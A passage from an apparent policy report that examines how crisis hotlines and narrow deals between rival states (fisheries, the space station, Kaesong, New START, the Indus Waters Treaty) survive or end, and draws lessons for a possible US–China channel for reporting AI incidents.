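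The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on the same alert level as in October 1973. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia". Washington could have sent a similar message on the hotline in 1973 but did not, so the difference had more to do with what it wanted Moscow to think than with the equipment.

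The line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report, using message counts from the American centre's director, that notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, rose from 1,704 in 2021 to 2,073 in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, but the two countries kept testing the line and announcing missile launches. Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States and has an obvious attachment to such arrangements, but she and Zhukov concede that message counts cannot prove that the risk of war has fallen.

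### India and Pakistan after May 2025

In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Every 1 January since 1992, each country's foreign ministry has given the other country's diplomats a list of its nuclear sites. They kept this up through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001–2002 and an exchange of air strikes in 2019.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, drones and aircraft, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India had already suspended the treaty that divides their shared rivers. The two governments still exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan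 exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, credits the 1988 agreement with keeping nuclear sites unharmed during the fighting. That is hard to establish, because both governments had good reason to avoid spreading radiation over a shared region or provoking a nuclear response even without the agreement. Exchanging the lists also requires very little of them. The lists leave out some sites, and specialists quoted in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) call the agreement "largely symbolic".

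The status of the 2007 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents is less clear. It runs for five years at a time and can be renewed only if both governments agree. They renewed it in 2012 and 2017, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That term ended in February 2022, and neither government appears to have announced another. The Stimson Center still counted the agreement among the two countries' nuclear arrangements in 2024. Its legal status after May 2025 is uncertain, and no accident has ever led either government to use it.

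On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the 2007 agreement would not have covered it. The two countries' foreign secretaries had a hotline for preventing misunderstandings, but the Indian foreign secretary did not use it. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. As far as the Stimson Center could tell, the foreign secretaries had not used the line in any crisis.

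The Indian and Pakistani armies have a separate line between their directors general of military operations, whose staffs normally speak every week. The line did not prevent the fighting in 2025. According to the Indian director general, his side contacted Pakistan after India's first strikes and got only a warning of retaliation. But on 10 May his Pakistani counterpart called him, and they agreed to stop firing.

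A 1991 agreement requires Indian and Pakistani ships to stay at least three nautical miles apart, but it did not prevent a warship from each country from colliding in the north Arabian Sea in September 2026. India accused Pakistan of breaking the agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026).

### Russian and American aircraft over Syria

When Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015 to support President Bashar al-Assad, an American-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State group there. On 20 October the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It set rules of conduct and radio frequencies for aircrews, and established a telephone line between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian base at Hmeimim in Syria. Both sides kept the full text secret.

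Washington called the arrangement "deconfliction", meaning that the two air forces would stay out of each other's way. It refused to use the word "cooperation" because it opposed Assad and thought Russia's bombing was helping him more than it hurt the Islamic State. It also did not want to share responsibility for Russia's targets, so the memorandum excluded joint zones, intelligence and target lists. Another reason was legal, since Congress had restricted spending on military cooperation with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

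Officers used the line daily but could still get the details wrong. In September 2016, coalition aircraft attacked Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, believing them to be Islamic State fighters. An American military investigation found that the coalition had given the Russians an inaccurate location beforehand. When a Russian officer called to report the mistake, his usual contact was away from the desk, and he chose to wait. The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during the 27 minutes he waited. An agreed code word for "stop" that any officer on duty could act on might have saved lives.

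In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. It first used the line to warn Russian personnel at the base. Russia said it was suspending the memorandum, then agreed in May to restore it. On 18 June an American fighter shot down a Syrian bomber that had attacked American-backed forces. Russia said it was suspending the memorandum again and would track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. It accused the Americans of failing to use the line before the shootdown, while the coalition said it had phoned the Russians earlier that day to calm the fighting. General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American officer, said after Russia's announcement that the two sides were still talking on the line.

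Moscow could thus protest in public while its officers kept answering the phone, since the calls also protected Russian pilots. The line did not ensure honest answers. In February 2018 the coalition watched a force assemble near an American outpost in eastern Syria and asked Russian officers about it, who said the force was not theirs. When the force attacked, American aircraft and artillery killed many of its members, including Russian mercenaries. The Russian officers may have lied, or they may not have known what the mercenaries were planning.

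### Unanswered calls to China

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission. For hours, American diplomats and officers could not get a senior Chinese official on the phone. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

A hotline is of little use in a crisis if one side will talk only when relations are good. The United States and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said five days later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

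Beijing is reluctant because it regards American patrols near its coast as the cause of the danger, and suspects that a reliable crisis line would make Washington bolder about continuing them. Specialists often report a Chinese comparison of crisis lines to seat belts, which could encourage a reckless driver to speed up. In a 2023 paper quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, China put preventing crises ahead of controlling them and criticised the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks.

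Chinese officers may also avoid answering a call before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, because they could say the wrong thing and be punished. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government unused to exchanging routine messages without constant supervision from its leaders. Finally, silence is an easy way for China to show anger, and uncertainty about what China will do next may make the other side more careful.

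China does exchange some notices with other governments. It has an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches, and in September 2024 it gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. Staff had time to prepare for these contacts, and none of them required China to explain an accident immediately.

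### Does routine use keep a line open?

| Channel | Ordinary traffic | Hard moment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | Hourly tests | Arab–Israeli wars, 1967 and 1973 | Leaders used it |
| Naval agreement | Complaints and a yearly review | Afghanistan; Nicholson's death | 1980 review went ahead; 1985 review called off |
| Risk reduction centres | Frequent notices, tests every two hours | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Line stayed open |
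| India–Pakistan site lists | One exchange a year | Fighting in May 2025 | Exchange continued |
| India–Pakistan army line | Weekly calls | Fighting in May 2025 | Carried the ceasefire call |
| India–Pakistan foreign secretaries' line | Little or none | Stray missile, 2022 | No call |
| Syria flight safety line | Daily calls | Strikes and shootdown, 2017 | Russia announced suspensions; officers kept talking |
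| US–China defence link | Occasional calls between senior officials | Balloon, 2023 | China refused a call |

At first sight, hotlines that are used often work better than those that are rarely used. Regular use gives staff practice, exposes broken equipment and shows whether messages reach the right ministry. It also makes a call less likely to seem like weakness.

But governments may use a line often because they already want it to last. Russian and American pilots had to avoid each other every day, so they had a strong reason to keep talking even without the habit. India and Pakistan offer a slightly better comparison, because the same two enemies have both kinds of line. The weekly army line worked in 2025, while the foreign secretaries did not use theirs in 2022. But these lines differ in more than how often they are used, because generals directing the fighting have more urgent business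 with each other than diplomats do.

The site lists suggest that a fixed date can matter as much as frequent contact. Because the exchange is due every 1 January, neither government has to decide each year whether relations are good enough for it, and skipping one would be conspicuous. The original hotline also suggests the value of routine. Leaders rarely used it, but technicians tested it every hour, so it was ready when Kosygin wanted to use it.

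Korea provides the clearest evidence that routine use does not by itself keep a hotline open. Officials in North and South Korea used to call each other every day at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The North cut these lines in 2016, 2020 and 2021, and stopped answering again in April 2023. Yet its army kept answering routine calls from the American-led UN Command on a separate line at the border village of Panmunjom. Since both lines were in regular use, routine cannot explain why the North stopped answering only one of them. It apparently wanted to punish the South and still have a way to reach the Americans.

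Routine use seems to protect a channel from neglect, confusion and nervous officials, but not from a leader who stops answering as a signal to the other side. It does let the other side find out sooner. South Korea knew by nine o'clock that nobody was answering, while a government with an emergency-only line might not find out until it had an accident to report.

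## Keeping other disputes out through separate staff, separate money and written clauses

Governments can stop using even a busy hotline because of a sanctions law, a budget vote or an angry president. They have used at least seven methods to protect narrow deals from such pressures. Most deals combine several, so it is hard to tell how much any one contributed.

| Device | How it works | Pressure it should resist |
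|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Technical experts do the work | Diplomats' quarrels entering the meetings |
| Yearly routine | The date and agenda repeat | Having to decide each year whether to meet |
| Physical interdependence | Each side controls something the other needs | The temptation to walk out |
| Separate money | Each side pays its own costs, or they barter | Payment bans, and the charge of funding an enemy |
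| Legal exemption | A sanctions or technology law spares the deal | Broad bans aimed at something else |
| Written promise | The text commits both sides to continue whatever happens | Leaders who want to use the deal as leverage |
| Low visibility | Officials say little in public | Attacks from politicians at home |

### Cod in the Barents Sea

Norway belongs to NATO, arms Ukraine and applies most EU sanctions against Russia. It also negotiates with Russia every year over how many fish their fleets may catch in the Barents Sea, and every negotiation since 1976 has ended in an agreement (Jørgensen 2026, *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet*). When Norway froze most official cooperation with Russia in 2022, it kept fisheries as one of a few "critically important" exceptions.

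Specialists do most of the work of the joint Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission. The agenda for its December 2025 session included marine litter, satellite tracking of vessels and procedures for closing fishing grounds (Den blandede norsk-russiske fiskerikommisjon, 2025). Norway's delegation has combined officials, marine scientists and industry bodies, according to Sjømat Norge, a seafood industry association that took part. Since the 1990s the commission has handed many of its harder technical questions to a permanent committee and other expert groups.

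The scientists also kept a shared method. In 2022 the international council that advises on North Atlantic fish stocks suspended its Russian members. Norwegian and Russian scientists formed their own group that spring and kept using the council's models. In 2025 the group advised cutting the cod quota by 21 percent. Russia's fisheries agency promoted an alternative calculation, by Russian scientists in the group, that supported a 7 percent cut. The two governments settled on 16 percent, somewhat closer to the group's official advice.

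Norway and Russia would both lose a great deal if their cod agreement collapsed. *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) values the fishery at nearly $3 billion a year. Young cod feed in Russian waters and move into Norwegian waters when they mature. Without the agreement, Russian trawlers would probably lose access to the bigger fish on the Norwegian side, and Russia might catch the young cod before they reached Norwegian waters. Jørgensen compares this shared risk to a balance of terror.

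Sanctions have strained the arrangement since 2022. When Norway closed its ports to Russian ships, it exempted fishing vessels, but that autumn it limited them to three ports. Russia reserved the right to suspend the agreement if Norway restricted access further. Norway did so, but Russia stayed in the agreement. The three ports had previously handled more than 90 percent of the fish that Russian vessels landed in Norway, so the limits probably had little effect on the Russian fleet.

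A more serious dispute began in July 2025, when Norway joined EU sanctions on two Russian companies, Norebo and Murman SeaFood. The EU linked them to Russian spying and sabotage, which they deny. Together they catch 40 to 50 percent of Russia's Barents Sea cod, and the sanctions meant they would lose their licences in Norwegian waters. In August the head of Russia's fisheries agency, Ilya Shestakov, said Russia would close its waters to Norwegian vessels unless Norway reconsidered within a month. The minutes of that month's meeting, released only in December, show a milder position, with Russia reserving the right to take countermeasures and to leave the commission's working groups. The deadline passed without comment from Shestakov.

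Norway and Russia had planned to negotiate from 8 to 12 December, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norwegian–Russian fisheries negotiations to be held in December* (2025), but they finished on the 18th. Norway kept its sanctions, and Russia scaled back its work on enforcement, statistics and research, as High North News' *Russia Downscales Parts of Fisheries Cooperation* reported. Russia also left the group that compares data to detect overfishing. Jørgensen thinks Russia dropped the work that it considered unimportant or that let Norway see too much. The quotas survived, but the means of checking them weakened. Under an AI deal, too, experts could keep meeting and signing documents after one side had stopped sharing the data needed to check whether it was keeping its promises.

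The latest round, held in Istanbul in October 2026, was the first in person since 2019. *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (Bye, 2026) reports a cod quota of 325,000 tonnes, up 14 percent from the lowest level since 1991. *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports an 18 percent rise in the haddock quota. The two sides also approved a joint research programme for 2027. Norway's fisheries minister said the sanctions had again affected the talks.

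A month later a court in Oslo ruled that Norway could refuse licences to 20 Norebo vessels. The court rejected the companies' argument that the refusal broke the 1976 fisheries agreement, according to ABC Nyheter's *Russisk fiskerigigant tapte mot Norge* (2026).

The experts and the yearly meeting made cooperation easier to continue, but they probably do not explain why Russia backed down in 2025. Its fishing industry wanted diplomacy, and Moscow wanted to keep the EU out of managing the Barents Sea. The case shows that specialists can protect a working method as long as both governments still want the result.

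### Two halves of a space station

Neither Russia nor the United States could easily run its segment of the International Space Station alone. The American segment supplies most of the electricity and normally keeps the station pointing the right way. Russian engines raise its orbit and help with steering. When Washington announced sanctions on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe. Russia never carried out this implied threat, which would have endangered its own cosmonauts and cost it the station.

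At least one Russian and one American must be aboard the International Space Station at all times to operate their countries' segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. If Russians flew only on Russian spacecraft and Americans only on American ones, a fault that grounded one type could leave one segment without its crew. NASA and Roscosmos therefore agreed in July 2022 to give each other seats. The swaps were still going on in February 2026, when the cosmonaut Andrey Fedyaev arrived on an American Dragon, according to NASA's *Roscosmos cosmonaut Andrey Fedyaev enters the International Space Station* (2026). Russia has agreed to continue the swaps and keep operating the station through 2030.

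NASA and the Russian space agency now barter seats on each other's spacecraft. Between 2011 and 2020 the United States had no crew vehicle, so NASA paid Russia to carry its astronauts. Congress had to write exceptions into a law that restricted such payments because of Russian technology sales to Iran. Bartering doesn't require a bank, and politicians have no payment to object to.

Physical interdependence has probably been the strongest of the seven devices, but it takes years to build and can fade. American cargo ships, for example, have now shown that they can also raise the station's orbit. Rivals may also be unable to create such dependence once relations are bad. In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argues that space cooperation follows better relations, noting that the station partnership came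 about only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Dan Hart, a former space executive, replies that Americans and Soviets negotiated the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz docking in the middle of the Cold War. But Nixon and Kosygin signed that agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972, when relations were improving, so the example fits Cheng's argument better.

### The promise at Kaesong

Money was a weak point of the Kaesong industrial zone, just north of the border between the two Koreas. About 120 South Korean companies employed some 54,000 North Koreans there. The companies paid the wages in dollars to a North Korean state agency, which passed on only part to the workers.

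The zone started production in 2004. South Korea cut almost all its other trade with the North in 2010, after blaming it for sinking a South Korean warship, but spared Kaesong. In April 2013 the North withdrew its workers during a confrontation over its latest nuclear test and American–South Korean military exercises, and the factories stood idle for five months.

On 14 August 2013 the two governments agreed to reopen the zone. They promised in writing to keep the border crossing open and the workers coming, whatever the political situation, and set up a joint committee to run the zone. It stayed open in August 2015, when the two armies exchanged artillery fire. Then the North tested another nuclear device in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket on 7 February. Three days later South Korea shut the zone. The North expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze the companies' assets and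 cut two hotlines.

The clause set no penalty, and the joint committee was made up of officials from the two governments, so no independent body could rule that either had broken it. The negotiators had also been thinking mainly of another North Korean walkout, but it was the South that closed the zone.

Kaesong's earlier survival had also made it more tempting to use as leverage, since closing it was one of the few economic punishments Seoul had left after cutting most other trade. The government said that about $120 million had flowed to the North through Kaesong in 2015 and was helping to pay for weapons. A South Korean review panel concluded in 2017 that the government had not had enough evidence for the claim about weapons, but by then the factories had been closed for almost two years.

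Breaking the deal and closing Kaesong let South Korea's president show that she was punishing the North, while South Korean companies lost their factories and stock. The companies challenged the closure, but South Korea's Constitutional Court rejected their case in 2022.

### Laws with an exemption

A law can interrupt a deal even when no leader is attacking the deal. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first added to a spending bill in 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The ban does not apply to multilateral meetings or to most other agencies. For example, the US military squadron that tracks objects in orbit regularly warns China about possible collisions. NASA can get an exemption by certifying to Congress that a contact poses no risk of sharing sensitive technology or information, and the FBI reviews the certification.

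NASA has used the exemption, for example to let American scientists apply to study Chinese Moon samples. Hart argues that paperwork and likely political attacks discourage the agency from proposing joint work, and that civil space contact has fallen almost to zero. Cheng answers that the limits are narrow and that China has shown little interest in cooperation anyway. Both explanations could be true, since NASA has little reason to go through a difficult approval process for a partner that may not reply.

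Banks and shipping companies showed similar caution when they avoided Russian food and fertiliser that sanctions allowed them to handle. An exemption works better if people do not have to apply for it each time. Norway's original port exemption covered fishing vessels as a category, so captains did not have to prove that their voyage qualified. Norway could still narrow it whenever it wished.

On 1 October 2025, China's space agency warned NASA that a Chinese satellite and an American one might collide, and offered to move its own while the American one held its course. Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said that month that this had never happened before, as Space.com reported in *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. For years, he said, NASA had sent China notes about possible collisions and often got no answer. Once, a Chinese satellite moved although NASA had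 asked China to keep it still.

The Wolf Amendment was still in force, so the law evidently allowed such a message. People at the conference where Drew spoke did not know whether China cared more about safety in orbit or simply had more satellites to lose, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. One message does not establish a regular practice, and there was no public sign of American help in November, when possible debris damage to a Chinese spacecraft delayed three astronauts' return. China brought them home in another of its own spacecraft.

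### The cost of keeping quiet

Low visibility can help a government retreat, and it let Russia drop its threats without admitting it. After the fisheries deal of December 2025, Russia's fisheries agency published no press release about the deal's contents, and Russian journalists had to get the quotas from Norwegian sources. Shestakov described the outcome so vaguely that some reports said Norway had lifted its sanctions.

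Keeping quiet backfired at NASA. By Cheng's account, Congress passed the Wolf Amendment after NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, refused to brief it on his visits to China. Hart calls the origin a personal dispute and cites Bolden's recollection that Representative Frank Wolf said he was going to "make us pay". The president's science adviser then held more meetings with Chinese officials to challenge the restriction, at a cost of about $3,500, and Congress cut his office's budget. No large group of voters depends on NASA's contact with China for a living, while politicians have something to lose by changing the law. Cheng said in The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* that "nobody wants to be seen as repealing it."

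The fisheries commission has more powerful supporters in Norway's coastal towns. But supporters cannot always save a deal. The Kaesong companies had strong reasons to keep the zone open, yet their government closed it within days of the rocket launch.

Few people would defend a deal on AI incidents, because the public would rarely notice when a warning had kept an accident from becoming a crisis. Officials could keep the messages confidential but tell legislators from the start that the channel exists, who uses it and what information it excludes. Opponents could then attack the channel early on, but they could not accuse the government of hiding its existence.

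### Which devices would work for AI

Specialist staff are harder to separate from politics in AI than in fisheries. The people who best understand an AI accident often work for the company whose model caused it. These companies compete with each other, and either government can impose sanctions on them. If Washington acted on Bessent's idea of sanctioning Chinese AI companies, an incident channel that relied on those companies' engineers could suddenly lose them. A partial solution, modelled on Norway's delegation, is for officials to run the channel and company experts to advise them. Each government would need enough technical staff of its own to continue if a company dropped out.

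Companies could also exchange emergency contacts, which satellite operators sometimes lack. An Amazon official estimated that about 1,500 working satellites passed through the orbits of Amazon's network, and said the company had contact details for only half of them. An executive at GalaxySpace, a Chinese operator, said his company knew whom to call about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. An AI company that discovered its agent in a Chinese hospital's computers might not know whom to call either.

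American export controls cover more than chips. Under them, explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer, even by phone, can count as an export. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its restricted trade list in January 2025, so an American company might need a licence to send it unpublished technical details. Hart also points to an American list of critical technologies that agencies must exclude from science agreements with China. The 2024 edition includes techniques for making AI safer.

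Case-by-case approvals like NASA's would be far too slow for an incident alert. Washington would do better to write a standing exemption before the first accident. The exemption could allow officials and companies to report what happened, which systems were at risk and how to stop the damage, but exclude model weights and instructions for repeating an attack. China would need a matching rule, because its companies also face restrictions on sending data abroad. An exemption for joint inspection would be much harder to write, since inspectors might need to see the information that export controls protect.

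Separate money should be the easiest device to copy. Each government could pay for its own staff and computers, and sending an alert would cost almost nothing. Routine meetings should work too, as long as the two sides hold them more often than the fisheries commission does, because AI systems change much faster than cod stocks and a yearly review could be out of date before the next one.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the space station, because American and Chinese developers can run their models without each other's daily help. The two governments could create some dependence by building a safety tool that neither could operate alone, but either might then suspect a backdoor or fear losing access in a crisis.

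A clause promising to keep the channel open regardless of other disputes would be easy to add. It could help a nervous official justify answering a call while the two governments were imposing sanctions on each other. But if a president ordered the official not to answer, the clause would not help, just as a similar clause did not keep the Kaesong industrial complex open.

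## How limited deals end

Governments rarely terminate a narrow deal outright. More often they suspend it to punish the other side, stop doing the work while the deal stays in force, declare that it no longer binds them, let it expire, or quarrel over whom it covers. How a deal ends affects how much warning the other side gets and how easily the two can start again.

### Suspended as punishment: China's eight measures

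Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China regards the island as its own territory, and on 5 August it cut eight kinds of contact with the United States. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) first lists three sets of military talks that China cancelled: those between regional commanders, those on defence policy, and meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea. China suspended the other five, as Zhang reported in *Beijing unveils sanctions on US over visit*: cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs, and talks on climate change.

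Beijing had picked forms of cooperation that Washington wanted. Chinese companies supplied many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs turned into fentanyl, and synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing about 70,000 Americans a year. The safety meetings also mattered more to the Americans than to the Chinese, because American ships and aircraft were patrolling near the Chinese coast.

Most of the contacts came back, but slowly.

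| Contact | When it resumed | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Work on drugs | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of migrants | By June 2024 | Up to 22 months |
| Regional commanders' talks | September 2024 | 25 months |

It is harder to date a restart for legal assistance and transnational crime.

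The United States made its clearest concession to resume the work on drugs. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put a Chinese police forensic institute on its restricted trade list over abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and China said the listing stood in the way of cooperation. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to restart the work on drugs and the military talks, and Washington took the institute off the list. Xi's dismissal of his defence minister, Li Shangfu, that October had also made the military talks easier, because China had refused a meeting of defence ministers while Li was under American sanctions.

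Washington did not change its policy on Taiwan, so the suspension failed to stop such visits. It did, however, win China a concession on another issue.

It is hard to tell how much the gap in meetings reduced safety. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the entire previous decade. That period began almost a year before China cancelled the safety meetings, so the cancellation cannot have started the trend, but it did remove the regular occasion for officers to discuss the interceptions.

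China used this method again on 17 July 2024, when it halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Eight months earlier, the two countries had held their first formal talks on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes a Chinese spokesman blaming American arms sales to Taiwan for damaging the "political atmosphere". Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suspects that Beijing had also found the earlier talks disappointing. If so, China gave up something it valued little, which would help explain why this channel has been slower to return than the others. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, wrote in March that the two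 governments had not sustained the dialogue.

### Hollowed out while in force: New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. To check the limits, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two sides exchanged data twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* They also notified each other whenever missiles and launchers moved or changed status.

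The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed, but inspections did not resume. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again. That August, Russia refused an American inspection, arguing that sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could take commercial flights.

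The treaty had a commission for such complaints, which was due to meet in Cairo that November. Russia postponed the session a day ahead, a decision made "at the political level", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. The rules required a new date within 45 days, but Russia would not set one. Early in 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation over both the inspections and the commission.

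Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the New START treaty but would keep to its limits. Russia stopped sending the data and notices the treaty required. The United States responded by withholding its own data in March and most of its notices from 1 June, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described these steps as reversible measures to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not have that effect. Each government could defend its response to the other, but after June they were carrying out very little of the treaty.

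The launch notices continued because they came under the separate 1988 agreement, and Washington also kept announcing major strategic exercises under another from 1989. One advantage of putting a warning duty in its own short agreement is that a government can leave the larger treaty without having to decide what to do about the warnings.

The numerical limits also outlasted the inspections, but compliance became less certain every year. American officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the end, according to *After New START* (2026). In its report on 2024, however, the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. Inspectors can determine how many warheads are on a missile much better than satellites can.

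In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Liang reports that six days later Russia's foreign minister promised to stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Nothing now legally binds either country to those limits. On 20 November 2026 the minister's deputy, Sergey Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that talks on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

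The agreements on launches and exercises did not depend on New START, so its expiry did not end them.

### Set aside by one party: the Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan share six rivers of the Indus basin, which flow through India or Indian-administered Kashmir before they reach Pakistan. In 1960, after nine years of talks with the World Bank's help, they agreed to divide them. India got the three eastern rivers and Pakistan got the three western ones, on which India may still irrigate some land and build hydroelectric plants within strict design limits. India also agreed to pay Pakistan £62 million over ten years towards new canals, and kept paying despite the 1965 war.

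The treaty gives most of the daily work to engineers. Each country appoints a commissioner, normally a senior water specialist, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission. It must meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan. Either commissioner can demand a prompt visit to a site. India's Ministry of Water Resources at one point counted 110 meetings and 117 inspection tours.

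Disagreements go through three steps under *The Indus Waters Treaty*:

- The commission examines any "question" and tries to settle it.
- If it cannot, the question becomes a "difference", and either commissioner can send certain technical differences to a neutral expert, usually an engineer.
- Other differences become "disputes". The governments negotiate, and if that fails or drags on, either of them can call for a court of arbitration.

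The treaty's text also insulates it unusually well from other disputes. It covers only the use of the rivers, and neither side may cite it to support claims about anything else. It has no expiry date or exit clause, and it stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it. It survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

Disputes under the treaty began well before it ended. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to rule on the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishanganga and Ratle, while India asked for a neutral expert on the same plants. The treaty does not let the World Bank choose between the two requests. The Bank paused both for more than five years, then appointed an expert and a court chairman in October 2022 (World Bank 2018, since updated). India took part before the expert but boycotted the court, because the treaty rules out a court while an expert is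 considering the same matter. India also asked to renegotiate the whole treaty in January 2023 and again in 2024. The commission held its last regular meeting in May 2022.

India blamed Pakistan for the killings in Kashmir that led to the fighting of May 2025, though Pakistan denied involvement. On 23 April, the day after the attack, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) points out that the treaty doesn't contain the word "abeyance". India also didn't specify how Pakistan could show it had met the condition.

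On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration ruled unanimously that India's declaration had no legal effect. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the court held that even if the accusation was true, terrorism would not be a serious breach of a treaty that concerns only water. It also found that this kind of treaty stays in operation during armed conflict. It ordered India not to pour concrete for key parts of the Ratle plant until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which the court expects in July 2027. India called the court illegally constituted and rejected the ruling.

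By 20 November 2026 there was "absolutely no change" in India's position, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position* (Bishnu J, 2026). The court and Pakistan consider the treaty in force, but the routine cooperation it created has largely stopped.

The rivers still flow because India cannot hold back much more water until it builds reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). *The Indus Waters Treaty at a Crossroads*, by the Pakistani think tank CISS, reports that flows through two Indian dams fell for short periods after the announcement. India is also planning a tunnel to carry water from the Chenab, one of Pakistan's rivers, to the Beas, one of India's. In August 2026, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called "every drop of water" a red line (Ranjan, *The Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026).

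One part of the cooperation, flood warnings, reappeared in another form. The treaty requires each country to share what it knows about unusual floods. In August 2025 India warned Pakistan of flooding on the Tawi, but it sent the message through its embassy and called it a humanitarian gesture. A government may be willing to give a warning even when it refuses to use the official channel for it. But this could delay the warning, because diplomats receive it first and have to find the engineers.

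### Left to lapse: Russian gas through Ukraine

In December 2019 Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, signed a five-year contract with Ukraine's Naftogaz to send gas through Ukrainian pipelines to customers in Europe. Gazprom promised to pay for 40 billion cubic metres of capacity a year from 2021, whether or not it used all of it.

The gas transit contract between Russia and Ukraine stayed in force through almost three years of full-scale war. Ukraine earned roughly $800 million a year in fees and spent much of that on running the pipelines, while Gazprom's sales along the route brought Russia several billion dollars a year. Ukraine tolerated this mainly because the governments sending it weapons and money still needed the gas.

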